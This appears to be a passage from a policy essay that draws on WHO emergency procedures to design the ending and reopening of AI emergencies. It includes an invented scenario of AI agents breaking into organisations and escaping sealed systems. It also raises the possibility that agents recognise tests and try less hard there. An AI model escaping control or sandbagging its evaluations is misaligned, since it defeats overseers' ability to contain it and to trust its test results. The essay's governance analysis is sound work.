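| Adviser separate from the decider | Supported the endings, but could not raise the question itself | Keep, with its own testers and the right to call a meeting |
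| Published reasons | Often vague, better since COVID-19 | Keep, with some technical details withheld |
| Measures that lapse unless renewed | Polio advice lapsed and ran past its legal limit | Keep, with protection against missed deadlines |
| Restricted party can propose an end | Weak, with no deadline for a reply | Keep, in exchange for evidence |
| Exit test taken from the opening definition | Clear in principle, loose in practice | Keep, but set the measurements at the start |
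| Lesser status | Does not exist | Add, with an end date |
| Power to reopen | Needs a new declaration, which took 15 months for mpox | Make the first step automatic |

### Advice and published reasons

Separating the advisers from the official who decides lets experts give an opinion without answering for its political consequences. It also lets the public see when the official departs from that opinion, as happened with mpox in 2022. This separation would be harder to achieve in AI. The H1N1 committee was criticized over consulting fees of less than $10,000, and many leading AI researchers work for the developers or own shares in them. A panel could hear from such people as witnesses but should not let them vote.

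The panel would also need its own evidence. WHO's committees rely heavily on data from WHO's staff, which matters less when hundreds of laboratories and health ministries can contradict that data. An AI panel that relied on the regulator would be relying on whatever developers had told the regulator. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI safety institutes, which already test models under agreements with the companies, a formal role in crises. Staff from several countries' institutes could test models for the panel if the law guaranteed their access, which companies can currently withdraw.

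WHO's committee cannot itself propose ending an emergency. That does little harm while the measures are only advice, but with binding controls an official could keep an emergency open by not asking the committee whether to end it. An AI panel should therefore be able to call its own meeting and publish its view.

Publishing the reasons for a decision would be more useful in an AI emergency than it has been in health emergencies. Anyone who doubted Tedros in May 2023 could look up the death figures, but few outsiders could check a claim that an AI developer's containment now works. The regulator would have to withhold some details of how agents escaped, because a full account could help them or someone else do it again. It could still publish the test, the number of attempts, the results, how the panel split and which condition of the definition no longer applied.

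### Time limits and proposals to end

An expiry date matters more when a measure has legal force. The lapses in the polio recommendations, which were not binding, probably changed little. But if a binding ban on training a model lapsed because an official missed a deadline, the developer could resume training immediately. Without an expiry date, the official could keep the ban in place until someone stopped her. A sensible compromise would be a single automatic extension of two weeks, with notice to the legislature, after which the controls would end.

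Expiry also gives a developer a reason to delay handing over records that the regulator needs to justify a renewal. The law should pause the time limit for any company that withholds evidence. WHO got around its own limit by reissuing the same advice, so a legislature should have to approve any control that lasts more than a year, even if it is reissued under a different name.

A country where a health emergency has occurred can propose ending it, and an AI developer under emergency restrictions should have the same right. In exchange, the developer would have to open its records and admit testers, which would give the regulator evidence it badly needs. The regulator should reply within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and give reasons. Victims and customers should also be able to submit their views, since the developer almost always benefits from an earlier end.

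It is less clear whether AI developers should be released from controls one at a time. WHO lets individual countries leave the polio measures when they meet the conditions, without disadvantaging the others. Among AI developers, the first to resume would put pressure on the rest. Individual release would suit controls that deal with one company's poor containment. If the purpose is to slow the whole industry, the controls would have to end for everyone together.

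### The test for ending

Ending an emergency when it no longer meets the definition used to declare it makes it harder for officials to change the criteria later. For example, an official who declared an emergency because AI agents were escaping could not prolong it because she had come to dislike the company's products. This protection has had limits at WHO, where the COVID-19 committee published priorities in October 2022 that it did not really apply in May 2023, and "extraordinary" has meant different things for different diseases.

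A good definition of an AI emergency would combine a dangerous capability with a failure to control it, so that the emergency ends when developers and defenders can reliably control what the model can do. The WHO ended the West African Ebola emergency on roughly these terms in 2016, when the virus could still return but response teams could contain it. An emergency that lasted until the capability was gone would probably never end. Ending it when incidents stop would be simpler too, but the controls might then be the only thing preventing more incidents.

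Gomez and colleagues designed a checklist for deciding when to escalate, but it is also useful for deciding when an emergency should end. To judge whether harm is reversible, they ask in turn whether people can contain it, regain control, repair the affected systems, and restore society to its earlier state. An emergency could end after the first three steps. The fourth may take years and belongs in a long-term programme like the one that followed Zika.

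Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action. The regulator should therefore publish the method of measurement with the declaration, before anyone knows whom that method will favour. Ending the emergency should also require a margin of safety beyond the threshold for declaring it. WHO can use the same threshold for both decisions because a mistaken ending usually takes weeks to do much harm.

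### Stepping down and reopening

WHO has no status between declaring an emergency and not declaring one. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies* reports that the COVID-19 committee split at its first meeting on 22 January 2020, citing limited information about severity and transmission, and that Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January. A middle level might have allowed an earlier warning.

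For AI, the case for a lesser status is stronger, because the regulator could lift some legally binding controls and keep others. OpenAI did something like this when it resumed training in October 2026 without live internet access. China's emergency framework, which now covers AI, ends with a recovery phase, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A lesser status would need its own end date, or officials would leave developers under it indefinitely.

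The procedure for reopening an emergency would need the biggest change. WHO has to make a new declaration, and Tedros did not convene a committee on the new mpox strain until about eleven months after its outbreak began. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. Those conditions could come from Gomez and colleagues' list of events that need no proof of harm. The automatic step should be brief and narrow, such as disconnecting a model's agents from the internet for two weeks while the panel meets, because a false alarm would otherwise cause too much disruption.

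Automatically reopening an emergency cannot undo a theft of model weights or the release of a pathogen. For such dangers, the ability to reopen an emergency is a poor reason to close it, and the regulator should wait for stronger evidence before doing so than it would need for a fault it could quickly contain.

### An invented emergency with three reviews

Every number in this example is invented. AI agents built on one developer's model break into 60 organisations in 12 countries over three days. An international regulator with binding powers over the four leading developers declares an emergency. Its director bans large new training runs and cuts the developers' agents off from the live internet. The controls expire after three months unless she renews them. A panel of nine experts with its own testers advises her.

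She publishes the exit test on the first day. At each developer, testers will tell agents to break out of a sealed system, and must show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If every attempt fails, this takes about 3,000 attempts. With a true success rate of one in 1,000, the chance of that many failures in a row would be:

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

| Evidence at the review | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
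|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks since the last known break-in | 10 | 23 | 49 |
| Developers that have admitted the testers | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Successful break-outs in tests | 9 in 1,500 | 2 in 4,000 | 0 in 12,000 |
| Test networks the best model can hack when told to | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Victims sure that the agents have gone | 31 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

The controls cost developers and customers $150 million a week, $50 million of it from the internet restriction. Another attack would cost $20 billion. Without controls, agents would try to break out ten times a day across the four companies, and one in ten successful break-outs would lead to an attack. No attack can happen while the internet restriction is in force.

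**Three months.** After ten quiet weeks, agents still succeed in 0.6% of the tests. If the director lifted the controls, she could expect five or six break-outs in the next three months and a 42% chance of another attack, with an average loss of about $8.4 billion. Renewing the controls costs just under $2 billion. The panel unanimously advises renewal, and she agrees. If the developers have fixed the problem since the tests, that $2 billion is the cost of ending the emergency too late. She also announces that she will not consider a proposal to end the emergency from any developer that keeps the testers out.

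Both successful break-outs happened at the same company. The other three companies, which propose ending their own restrictions, each had none in 1,000 attempts, but that result rules out only success rates above about three in 1,000. The company with the break-outs had an observed rate of two in 1,000, so the tests do not yet show that the others are safer.

If the director lifted both controls, the chance of an attack in the next six months would be just under 9%, an expected loss of about $1.7 billion. Keeping both for that long would cost $3.9 billion, and keeping only the internet restriction would cost $1.3 billion. The panel votes six to three for a lesser status, which lifts the training ban and keeps the internet restriction for six more months, and the director accepts. Under WHO's all-or-nothing rules she would have had to keep both controls or lift both, and on these figures she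 would have lifted both. The main harm from closing the emergency too late would be the unnecessary training ban, which would also give developers outside the scheme time to catch up.

**At twelve months**, all four developers pass the exit test. The results rule out an overall success rate above about one in 4,000, so the average loss from ending the restriction is at most $0.9 billion over the next six months, compared with $1.3 billion for keeping it. The panel votes seven to two to advise ending the emergency. The dissenters note that three victims still cannot be sure the agents have gone, and that the best model is better at hacking than it was at the start. The director ends the emergency because she had defined it by agents escaping control. Under a definition based on hacking ability, the emergency would have to continue, because that ability has increased.

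She keeps routine testing and adds an automatic trigger. A confirmed break-in will cut the agents off from the internet within an hour, for two weeks, while the panel meets. The original attack reached about 20 organisations a day, so waiting two days for a meeting could let an attack reach another 40. Even with the trigger, this ending could be premature. Agents might recognise the sealed test systems and try less hard there than they would outside, in which case 12,000 clean results would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

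The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If developers doubled their use of agents, the average loss could reach $1.7 billion, and the restriction might be worth keeping. It might also be worth keeping if it cost half as much. This kind of calculation will nearly always favor keeping a cheap control, which is one way an emergency can become permanent. It also leaves out the downside of letting one official decide, for another six months, whose agents may use the internet. For both reasons, the exit test she published on the first day should carry more weight than the cost estimate.
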